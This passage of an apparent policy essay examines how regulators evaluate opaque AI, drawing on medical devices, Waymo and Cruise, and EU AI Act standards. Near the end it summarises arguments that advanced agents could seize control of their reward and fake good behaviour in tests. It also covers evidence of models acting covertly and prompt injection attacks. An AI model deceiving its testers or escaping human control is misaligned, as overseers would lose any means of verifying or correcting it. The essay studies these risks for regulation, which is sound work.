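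The provider of product (b) might, for example, plan to retrain its assistant every six months, test each version on 30,000 new cases and keep the old version if the new one makes more dangerous errors. This would deal with the earlier problem that a hospital could never collect 30,000 cases on a model that changed every month. The regulator would approve the test, and every later version would have to pass it.

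A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can describe beforehand. If another company supplies the language model and replaces it, the provider of product (b) may not know what has changed or why. The FDA's summary sets out one procedure for all AI-enabled devices and no separate one for language models. The provider could contract for a fixed version of the model or treat each replacement as a new device.

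### Driverless cars

California gives permits for driverless cars in stages. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to deploy them. Rules from April 2026 require 50,000 test miles at each phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

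This mileage is weak evidence by itself. If a car completes 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the rule of three excludes only rates above 60 injury crashes per million miles, while human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 4. The regulator therefore has to rely mostly on other evidence. The new rules also include stricter criteria for safety readiness.

A permit also specifies where a company may operate and in which vehicles, which the industry calls the operational design domain. In November 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) let Waymo operate in more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, and use a new vehicle. Waymo could not carry passengers in the new areas or the new vehicle until a second regulator approved its passenger safety plan, which happened in August 2026 (CPUC, 2026).

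**The Cruise suspension.** On 2 October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in San Francisco after a hit-and-run driver had struck her (Silicon Republic, *California suspends Cruise's robotaxi permit over safety risks*, 2023). On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

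The California DMV judged the cars unsafe for public operation and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. It wrote in its suspension order that Cruise had failed to disclose at a meeting on 3 October that the car had tried to pull over after the collision. This manoeuvre increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. The DMV could withdraw the permits without understanding the software, but it needed an honest account from Cruise of what the car had done. Cruise has since lost both permits, according to the California State Assembly.

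Waymo regularly publishes its crash data. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crash rates, counting crashes regardless of fault, with the rates of police-reported crashes for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. It adjusts the human rates to reflect the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

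| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

(Waymo shows its confidence intervals only in charts. Those in the table come from a Poisson calculation on its crash counts, about 3, 183 and 80, and treat the human rates as exact.)

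The comparison depends on how human injury crashes are counted and which drivers are included. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters. The human drivers also include people who are drunk or distracted and people in old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles also compared Waymo with newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than these newer cars and 92% fewer than drivers overall.

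Most of these figures come from Waymo or from research it took part in, but outside researchers also found a large reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The institute counted only crashes serious enough that the police would probably have recorded them.

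Waymo still has too few miles to compare deaths separately, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation would lead us to expect. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The comparison also combines many versions of the software, so the rates do not describe any single version. Waymo relies on other evidence to approve each release, including a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

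A car can drive past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, so a crash rate may not reflect the danger. Austin's school district documented 19 such violations by Waymo cars. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software fix, which it said it had already installed in November. Most of the incidents known to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), happened after that. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

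Waymo was the first American company to offer the public fully driverless freeway rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. It later recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove onto closed stretches of freeway, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).

In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways because cars had entered active construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) adds that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy. The cars continued to drive on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest.

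### The products that leave no record

Waymo and the 240 European devices are not a representative sample of opaque software, because they are the products that reached the public. The figure of 240 comes without a count of the devices that assessors refused or that companies abandoned before applying. A developer whose network does badly in private tests has little reason to publish the results.

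The driverless car data has the same gap. The Insurance Institute identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies' mileage was not available. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it covers every company that reports crashes to the federal regulator, but it cannot show which company crashes most often. In California, the number of companies with a permit to test with a driver has fallen from 58 to 36, and the count does not show how safe the cars were at the companies that no longer have one.

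Researchers could document the failure of one driving system, Autoware.Universe, because its software is open source. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested it in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested and crashed about three times per thousand miles, which they estimated was roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe situations.

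Autoware may be much worse than the commercial systems that companies gave up on, but it shows how widely systems of the same general kind can differ. Waymo's record shows that a complex driving system can do well on city streets, but a regulator cannot infer from it how the next applicant's car will perform. Regulators also cannot easily tell when they have wrongly refused a product, because nobody counts the injuries it would have prevented.

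### How far the methods carry over to general-purpose models

Regulators in these four fields used much the same methods. They limited what the software could be used for, controlled changes to it, put a simpler safeguard around it, released it in stages and measured the results. All of these methods are easier to apply to a product with a single intended use than to a general-purpose model.

Narrowing the permitted use works for a product built on the model, such as product (b), but only if the limit is enforced. Waymo can stop its cars from leaving an approved area, but instructions saying that product (b) is only for triage do not stop a patient from asking it about a drug dose. The provider would need to block such questions, and the block might fail. Unexpected situations can still arise within a well-enforced limit, as they did with the closed freeway lanes.

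A developer can freeze a general-purpose model by leaving its parameters unchanged. This is technically simple, but it preserves the model's faults, and the model's users and surroundings continue to change. Plans agreed in advance are more practical for product (b), because its provider can define a triage test that each new version must pass. The developer of the underlying model would need such a test for every important use, including uses that customers have not yet invented.

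Simple safeguards work in a chemical plant because a sensor can detect the danger and closing a valve puts the plant into a safe state. The oxygen rule described earlier lets product (b) meet these two conditions in part. A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a pressure reading that would reveal bad legal advice or a subtly wrong diagnosis. Refusing to answer is often safe, but it can harm someone who is asking what to do about an overdose. Similarly, pulling over is normally a cautious thing for a car to do, but it caused harm in the Cruise crash.

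Staged release carries over better, at least while the developer runs the model on its own computers. The developer can start with a few customers and correct or withdraw the model for all of them at once. Waymo has the same advantage. When one of its cars entered a flooded road in April 2026, the company sent an interim update to its whole fleet the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. A small first stage can also miss rare harms, and customers may use the model in ways nobody tried during that stage.

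Measurement is the hardest to transfer. Waymo's results are informative because crashes are visible, federal rules require companies to report them, and miles provide a common unit for comparing its cars with human drivers. A triage tool could produce similar statistics if hospitals followed up their patients, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did, and the law required providers to report bad results as well as good ones.

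A regulator could count a general-purpose model's conversations, but a conversation about a recipe and one about chest pain carry very different risks. Many people would never learn that an answer had harmed them. The regulator would have to choose particular uses, define an error for each and find out how well people manage without the model. It could start with the uses where errors are most dangerous, but it could not infer from the results for triage whether the same model was safe for hiring.

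## What the attempt to write the AI Act's standards shows

CEN and CENELEC have been trying since 2023 to turn the AI Act's requirements into standards that assessors can apply. This will be impossible if the requirements cannot be specified. By the autumn of 2026 they had finished one standard, which covers how a company runs its AI work rather than how its AI systems perform.

### The record since 2023

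| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss an extended deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures to speed up the work |
| May 2026 | They release a draft standard on risk management for comment |
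| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk rules, and CEN and CENELEC adopt their first standard |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites that standard in the Official Journal |

The deadlines are from the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, when the remaining standards were still in development.

The emergency measures shortened the approval process. A European standard normally goes through an enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote on a draft, and then a formal vote on the revised text. Under the new procedure, a draft that passes the enquiry needs no second vote, and the drafting committee deals with any comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the procedure as exceptional and temporary. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's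 *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the drafting committee also adopted a calendar with strict deadlines for resolving comments.

With the shortcut, if an expert points out during the enquiry that a test can be gamed, the test may still go into the published standard and stay there until the next edition. The shortcut seems not to have been used for the first standard, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in a standards catalogue, records a formal vote stage that closed in June 2026.

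Legislators meanwhile delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI. The Parliament approved the amending law on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The EU's Official Journal published it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July, nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and emergency triage, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

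The agreed text that the Council of the EU released before the final votes mentions both the late standards and delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the Act. Legislators therefore attributed the postponement to these delays and did not claim that anyone had found the requirements impossible to meet.

### A standard for the company

The finished standard, EN 18286, specifies how a provider should set up and maintain a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). This is the set of written procedures a company follows to design, test and monitor its products and to handle complaints. The standard applies to every sector.

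CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation. A provider that follows the standard is now presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

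Under this presumption, regulators will assume that the provider of product (b), the triage assistant built on a language model, has adequate company procedures. The presumption does not cover whether the assistant is accurate or whether its residual risk is acceptable, because those requirements are in Articles 15 and 9.

EN 18286 is therefore weak evidence against Pouget, who doubted that experts could write tests of the system itself, not that they could write rules for a company's procedures. An auditor can check whether a company has a complaints procedure and whether its staff follow it, and the check is the same whether the system is a weighted sum or a neural network.

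The company that supplies the language model inside product (b) has even less to rely on. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards on general-purpose models. It refers their developers to a code of practice, but the European Parliament notes that the code cannot give them a presumption of conformity.

### The draft on acceptable risk

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is a better test of Pouget's claim. The 71-page document is meant to turn Article 9 into a procedure.

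The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has the provider first write a policy on how it will decide what risk is acceptable, then set criteria for each residual risk and for the system as a whole. The later steps largely follow those of Article 9.

The draft requires the criteria to be "objective" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose the provider of product (b) decides the assistant may rank at most 25 of every 1,000 heart attack patients as non-urgent. Two assessors who follow the standard can check whether the provider set this limit, what evidence it gave for the number and whether the assistant met the limit, and they should agree on the answers. The draft goes further in this respect than the American risk framework Pouget criticised.

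But a competitor could follow the same steps and set its limit at 60 patients. An assessor who thought 60 far too many would find no number in the standard to support her. She could object by citing the draft's definition of acceptable risk, which is a level of risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", but another assessor might interpret those values differently. By the definition used here, this part of the requirement is still unspecified.

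The draft limits the provider's freedom somewhat. The provider must consider the state of the art, and the draft recommends consulting other people, including those the system may harm, when setting the criteria. One annex discusses what evidence can support a criterion, but it is informative, so providers do not have to follow it.

According to a note in the draft's definitions, checking a system's conformity includes checking that "the overall residual risk" is acceptable. This fits the floor reading of Article 9 better than the flexible one. A standard cannot settle what a law means, and this one is only a draft, but it shows how the people writing it understand the requirement.

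Unforeseen failures are as hard to estimate under the draft as under Article 9 itself. However, the draft has a section on testing in real-world conditions, which could include a trial like the Swedish breast-screening one.

The number is probably missing because the standard covers very different products, not because AI systems are complex. No single figure could be right for a triage tool, a program that sorts job applications and a component that stops a factory machine. Any standard with such a wide scope has this problem. ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, applies to scalpels as well as software, and it contains almost the same sentence about acceptable levels. The gap would exist even if every high-risk AI system were as simple as product (a).

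The draft was due to go to enquiry in February 2025 but did not go until 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), collected comments until 9 July, and Germany's public enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). No overall result appears to be public yet.

Publication of prEN 18228 is planned for 30 March 2027. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. If prEN 18228 takes as long, providers will have about five months to apply it before the rules for the listed uses begin.

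### Whether a standard can cover fundamental rights

Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that nobody can use technical standards to certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and only a judge can determine whether one has occurred. Their objection is unrelated to neural networks. They say certification does work for product safety, and they still see a role for standards in encouraging good practice on fundamental rights.

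Suppose product (b) ranks women with heart attacks as non-urgent slightly more often than men with heart attacks. A standard can specify how to measure the difference and how many patients the test needs. Whether the difference is unlawful discrimination may depend on why it arises, what alternatives the provider had and how the hospital uses the rankings. A court would consider all of this after hearing from both sides, which a test laboratory cannot do.

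The draft standard prEN 18228 tries to fit rights into a risk procedure anyway. It counts any interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if the person loses nothing by it or never notices. It also separates qualified rights, which the law allows to be limited under certain conditions, from absolute rights, such as freedom from torture, which nobody may limit "under any circumstances".

This is awkward for absolute rights, which nobody may ever infringe. Someone applying a risk procedure must decide how probable a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable, and for an absolute right the natural limit is zero. But testing can never show that a probability is zero. By the rule of three, even a million trials without an infringement are consistent with a true rate of three in a million. An annex to the draft covers acceptability criteria for interferences with rights, though it too is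 only informative.

Gornet and Maxwell's argument is convincing about the certification of rights, but the Act requires less than that. Article 9 requires a provider to manage the risk to rights and judge what risk remains acceptable. Even if a provider has followed every standard and is presumed to have met this requirement, a patient can still sue for discrimination, and a court could rule for her. The argument also does not apply to the health and safety requirements, because an assessor can measure harms such as missed heart attacks without a judge.

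The choice of who sets the limits is harder to defend. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023) pointed out that the proposed Act and the draft request to the standards organisations linked standards to fundamental rights without explaining how the two should relate. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, found that standards organisations seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret those rights. If so, the engineers who drafted prEN 18228 reasonably left out the acceptable level, because they had no mandate to choose it. The decision then fell to the provider, who has an even weaker claim to make it and profits from a lenient answer.

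### Thresholds for each use

Bisconti and Galisai's plan, described earlier, would fill this gap by setting the thresholds in a separate standard for each field of use. In their view, the lack of a numerical threshold in prEN 18228 is not a flaw, because such thresholds belong in those separate standards.

The EU already does this for some products, as in its common specification for HIV tests. A similar document for triage software could set a maximum share of heart attack patients ranked as non-urgent and a minimum number of test cases, and list the patient groups that need separate results. Two assessors could apply it and get the same answer, whether the software was product (a) or product (b).

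This is a strong reply to the claim that the requirements can't be specified, at least for harms that people can count. It also resembles Pouget's own suggestion that regulators might set "high, possibly context-specific bars" for neural networks to avoid the technical details that nobody understands. In 2024 Pouget and Zuhdi wrote that the Act's standards would need to balance detail and legal clarity against flexibility, which is hard, but they evidently thought it worth attempting.

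The plan has limits. HIV tests all check for the same infection, and laboratories had long experience with them before anyone fixed the thresholds. No one has comparable experience with triage assistants, so the first thresholds would partly be guesses. The Act also covers many uses, each of which would need its own document and its own argument about values. Finally, specifying a threshold does not ensure that a given product can be shown to meet it, and for product (b) this could be impossible.

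### Why the standards are late

The missed deadlines could be a sign that the task is technically impossible. Pouget quoted Aleksander Madry, a machine learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying "we are not there yet" about the feasibility of effective AI standards. If engineers do not know how to test a neural network, a standards committee will not produce a test by a deadline. This explanation fits the fact that a management standard came first.

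But EN 18286 was also late. CEN and CENELEC adopted it 15 months after the original deadline, although nothing in it depends on understanding neural networks. The difficulty of testing AI therefore didn't cause the delay, and whatever did probably delayed the other standards too.

Slow consensus is the most obvious possible explanation for the delay. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would cut the average time for developing a European standard from about six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). CEN and CENELEC had less than two years for the AI standards. At the current average pace, they would finish in 2029. While the Act was still a proposal, Nigel Cory called the deadline in an early draft of the standardisation request "unworkable" in *The EU's Approach to AI Standards Is Protectionist*. Cory was writing for a think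 tank that opposed much of the EU's approach, but he was right about the timing.

The law also changed while the committees were writing the standards. According to the European Commission's amended request, the first request covered the technical areas of the Commission's 2021 proposal. The final Act appeared in July 2024, only nine months before the deadline. The committees also could not simply adopt existing international work. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office considered the international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, not fully aligned with the Act.

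Product safety committees had no earlier standard on fundamental rights to copy from, which probably added to the delay. Safety standards usually define harm as injury to health or damage to property or the environment. The draft standard prEN 18228 adds interference with rights to that definition, and therefore has to define several kinds of right. Definitions take up about 15 of its 71 pages.

Disputes over procedure explain less. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that the process lacked openness, as the European Commission's reply to the resulting inquiry records. The European Ombudsman observed in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that the standards organisations would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about fundamental rights as well as technical ones.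 In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the work more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). These criticisms are serious, but drafting continued during the inquiry, and the decision to skip formal votes came only after both deadlines had passed.

The delay is therefore poor evidence that the requirements cannot be specified, since a short deadline, a slow process and an unfinished law would have delayed standards for a simpler technology in much the same way. Nor is it evidence that they can be specified. The standards on accuracy and robustness, which would test Pouget's claim most directly, are not finished. If CEN and CENELEC complete the management and risk standards and then spend years failing to agree on how to measure robustness, the technical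 explanation for the delay will look much stronger.

### Pouget's predictions so far

Pouget feared weak standards built on flawed tests, and it is too early to judge whether he was right. EN 18286 has no tests of AI systems for a developer to game. The danger of a weak standard is greater with prEN 18228, though because it lacks a threshold rather than because it relies on a bad test. If the Commission cites the draft in its present form, a provider could choose a lenient criterion, meet it and claim a presumption of conformity with Article 9. A regulator that disagreed would have to show that the criterion was too lax.

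His second prediction, that the standards would be unhelpful or unfinished, has come closest to being right, since most were unfinished when the high-risk rules were due to apply. He expected regulators would then decide case by case, but so far legislators have moved the date instead, an option he had not listed.

He favoured refusing systems that cannot meet the minimum, but that has not happened. The postponement did nearly the opposite by letting a company sell a triage assistant in 2026 without complying with Article 9, though the law on medical devices may still apply. Legislators left the wording of Articles 8, 9 and 15 unchanged, so they did not lower the minimum either. If the standards on accuracy and robustness are still missing in December 2027, regulators will have to judge systems case by case or refuse them, unless the EU postpones the rules again.

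## The case for restricting systems that cannot be shown safe

Some providers will want to sell neural networks without being able to show that the networks meet the requirements. Pouget thought regulators should reject these networks, because providers should change a product that falls short of the legal minimum, and regulators should not lower the minimum to accommodate it.

On this view, the provider must also prove that its system meets the minimum, rather than the regulator having to prove that it fails. Who bears the burden of proof hardly matters for a well-understood product, because the evidence will settle the question either way. But when nobody understands a system, neither side may be able to prove anything, in which case the side with the burden of proof loses.

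### Who bears the burden of proof

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defended this principle in *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. He wrote that regulators of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches all require the provider to show that a product meets stated safety criteria before selling it. He added, "If that's not possible, so be it."

There are practical reasons to make the provider prove safety. The provider has the model, the training data and its own test results, while a regulator sees only what it can demand. The provider also collects the profits. If regulators had to prove danger, a company could protect its product by not examining it closely. Having to prove safety makes the company find out whether its system works. Russell expected safety rules to push developers into research on making AI predictable and controllable.

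A small calculation shows when the burden of proof matters. Suppose product (b), the triage assistant built on a language model, would catch 200 heart attacks in its first year that product (a), the scoring model, would miss. But it may have a hidden fault, in which case it would instead cause 2,000 extra misses before anyone noticed. (These numbers are invented.) If q is the probability of the fault, approving the assistant does more good than harm on average only when

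200 × (1 − q) > 2,000 × q

so q must be below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A regulator that can estimate q can simply compare it with 9%. A regulator with no idea of q needs a default, and refusal is a sensible one here because the possible harm is ten times the benefit. If the fault could cause only 200 misses, the break-even point would rise to 50% and refusal would be much harder to justify. Refusal can also do irreversible harm. If the fault does not exist, keeping the assistant out costs 200 missed heart attacks.

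Russell also proposed basic requirements that regulators could enforce without any measure of overall safety. A system that copies itself, breaks into other computers or defames real people would have to leave the market at once. He called such rules necessary but not sufficient for safety. Taken literally, the rule on defamation would probably have removed every major chatbot from sale. ChatGPT had already falsely claimed that an Australian mayor had been convicted of paying bribes, and Russell noted that further training makes unwanted answers rarer without eliminating them.

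### A high bar

Pouget would restrict neural networks by setting a high bar for each kind of use. For triage, the bar might be a randomised trial in which the tool misses no more emergencies than nurses do. For software that screens job applicants, it might be a test of whether equally qualified people from different groups get the same result. The regulator would only have to decide what result would convince it, without explaining how to build a reliable network, which nobody knows how to do.

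Pouget wanted Europe to keep such standards even under geopolitical pressure. He thought that ambiguous laws only delay deciding which systems are good enough, and the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules lends his view some support.

Pouget's policy would not necessarily ban neural networks. The Swedish breast-screening network might well have met such a standard. But he expected that the standards could in many cases rule out neural networks, and a regulator could ensure this by requiring, say, proof of no more than one error in a billion cases. The policy's effect depends almost entirely on how strict the standard is, which Pouget left to regulators.

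### Agents that nobody can safely test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article that Russell co-wrote, proposes a stricter rule that would bar developers from building certain systems, even for research.

The systems in question are long-term planning agents. Michael Cohen explained the term to Jakub Kraus on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in 2024. Such an agent is an algorithm that makes plans and prefers whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. The main examples are reinforcement learning agents, which learn to earn as much as possible of a numerical score called reward. The argument has five steps:

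1. A very advanced agent of this kind will be very good at getting reward.
2. People can withhold the reward or switch the agent off. An agent that can take control away from them will therefore expect more reward if it does so.
3. To find out whether an agent would do this, testers must give it either a real opportunity, which is dangerous, or a fake one.
4. A sufficiently capable agent may recognise the fake. It then has a reason to behave well, because developers will release it only if it passes.
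5. A clean test result is therefore what testers would see from a safe agent and from a dangerous one.

An example in the Bayesian terms used earlier illustrates the last step. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous. Safe agents always pass her test, and dangerous agents pass it 99% of the time because they usually recognise the test. When the agent passes, her estimate falls from 10% to 9.9%.

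Cohen told Kraus that fooling agents with better simulations could work for years and produce hundreds of papers, then fail with the first agent that detects the simulation. The earlier successes would give testers no warning, because they would all come from agents that could not detect it.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* concludes that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" agents of this type, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen described how a law might do this. Legislators would define long-term planning agents, list the capabilities that would let one escape human control, and estimate how much computing power and what kind of training would produce those capabilities. They would relax the ban once researchers had a way to verify that such an agent was safe.

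The ban would leave other designs available. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, since he expects them to act no more capably than the people they imitate. He has also designed an agent that works with one person in a sealed room and aims only for reward it can earn before the door opens, so it gains nothing by influencing the world outside. He admits this design would be inconvenient for many businesses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out a research plan for highly effective AI that is not an agent.

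Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents might be "not only benign but magnificent", but says nobody knows how to recognise them, so they could not be shown to be safe even if they were. The argument's fourth step has some experimental support, since the models that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied behaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed their reasoning about being in a test. The second step rests mainly on theory. It assumes, among other things, that the agent considers interfering with its source of reward to get more of it. Cohen thinks this assumption is likely to hold for advanced reinforcement learners but much less likely to hold for people, many of whom would refuse to plug themselves into a machine that gave them pleasant experiences.

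It is also unclear which of today's products would count. In 2024 Cohen regarded chatbots as weak reinforcement learners whose abilities came mostly from imitating human text. Developers have since used more reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length, which brings those models closer to the systems he had in mind.

### Restrictions in force

The EU already has a milder version of this rule for the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the voluntary code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the large-scale risks acceptable.

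To make that judgement, the developer defines tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It explains why staying below a given tier keeps the risk acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case its tests understate what the model can do. If the risk is too high, the developer has to hold the model back, restrict it or recall it, then add safeguards and assess the risk again. Before release, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

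The developer therefore has to make a case for safety, as Russell wanted, but it also chooses the criteria and makes the first judgement. The safety margin is particularly hard to set. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because users may get more out of it than the testers did. Safeguards have to allow for capabilities beyond that bound, and nobody can be certain how far beyond.

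The code has limited legal weight. Developers can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, and following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the copy published by Zacherl (2025) in *Code of Practice*. But signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and that Meta refused, saying the code restricts innovation. The European Commission lists Elon Musk's xAI as having signed only the safety chapter.

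There is little evidence yet of the code's effects. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce the underlying law, for example by ordering a recall, until 2 August 2026. No company appears to have publicly cited the rule on proceeding as its reason for withholding a model.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, about attacks in which someone hides an instruction in text that a language model will read, such as an email. The Centre warned that developers may never fully prevent these attacks, because a language model has no firm boundary between the instructions it should follow and the text it should only process. It advised developers to limit the damage a successful attack could do, and said that a language model may not be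 suitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

This advice has no legal force, but it applies Pouget's principle to a specific flaw. It is also less sweeping than his language about neural networks, because a model that is unacceptable for approving payments could still be acceptable for summarising public web pages.

### What people would lose

Google signed the code but warned that it and the AI Act "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI", The Decoder reported. Russell also takes the potential benefits seriously, estimating that general-purpose AI could raise world output about tenfold, a gain he valued at 14 quadrillion dollars. But that is the value of AI that works safely, so it is at least as much a reason to solve the safety problem as it is to release systems before the problem is solved.

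For the products that the AI Act covers, the loss from restricting complex systems depends on how well simpler ones can do the same job. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consists of meaningful measurements in a table. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A few short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS did.

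Medical predictions show a similar pattern. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a method that weights and adds up its inputs much as product (a) does. In the comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning was no better on average.

A later test supports only part of Rudin's claim. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) found that collections of decision trees generally beat neural networks on 45 sets of tabular data. A regulator could therefore refuse a neural network for such a task without losing accuracy. But a collection of hundreds of trees is very hard to read too, so the result doesn't show that an interpretable model would have done as well.

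Simple systems compare less well with complex ones when the task involves images, sound or ordinary language. Russell says neural networks perform about as well as humans at recognising speech and objects and at translation. A simple model, such as a weighted sum of a dozen readings, cannot interpret a mammogram or a patient's account of her pain. Refusing complex systems for these tasks means losing real benefits, and following Pouget's advice to use simpler ones in the meantime may mean having no system that can do the job.

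The measured benefit can still be misleading. Russell's research group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, and found that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. Anyone relying on those ratings would have greatly overestimated how well the programs would handle an unfamiliar opponent. This is a reason to discount an advantage that a provider has measured only on familiar cases, although it does not show that triage software has a similar weakness.

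### Development in other countries

Strict rules may also drive developers elsewhere. Pouget himself described the EU as worried that caution would weaken its global relevance, because the United States and China seemed more willing to let developers go ahead.

This matters less for a rule about products, because an American company that wants to sell to European hospitals has to meet the same requirements as a European one, so patients are protected wherever the engineers work. Europe might still lose jobs and expertise, and some companies might decide not to sell there. The number of American companies that signed the code suggests that many would rather accept some rules than leave, but this is weak evidence because the code lets them set their own criteria.

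The objection is much more serious for a ban on building dangerous agents. An agent that escaped human control in one country would put people in every other country at risk, and a national ban would do little to protect them. Cohen proposes signing treaties and verifying that countries comply, or restricting other countries' access to the necessary hardware. Russell thinks controlling hardware is more promising than controlling software. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, while policing the spread of software seems to him "essentially impossible".

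### Opaque people

Nobody can inspect a nurse's brain, yet hospitals let nurses rank patients without proof of how they think. It may therefore seem unfair to demand such proof from software. Nurses can also behave differently when someone is watching. Osogami (2025) notes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that people do this in job interviews.

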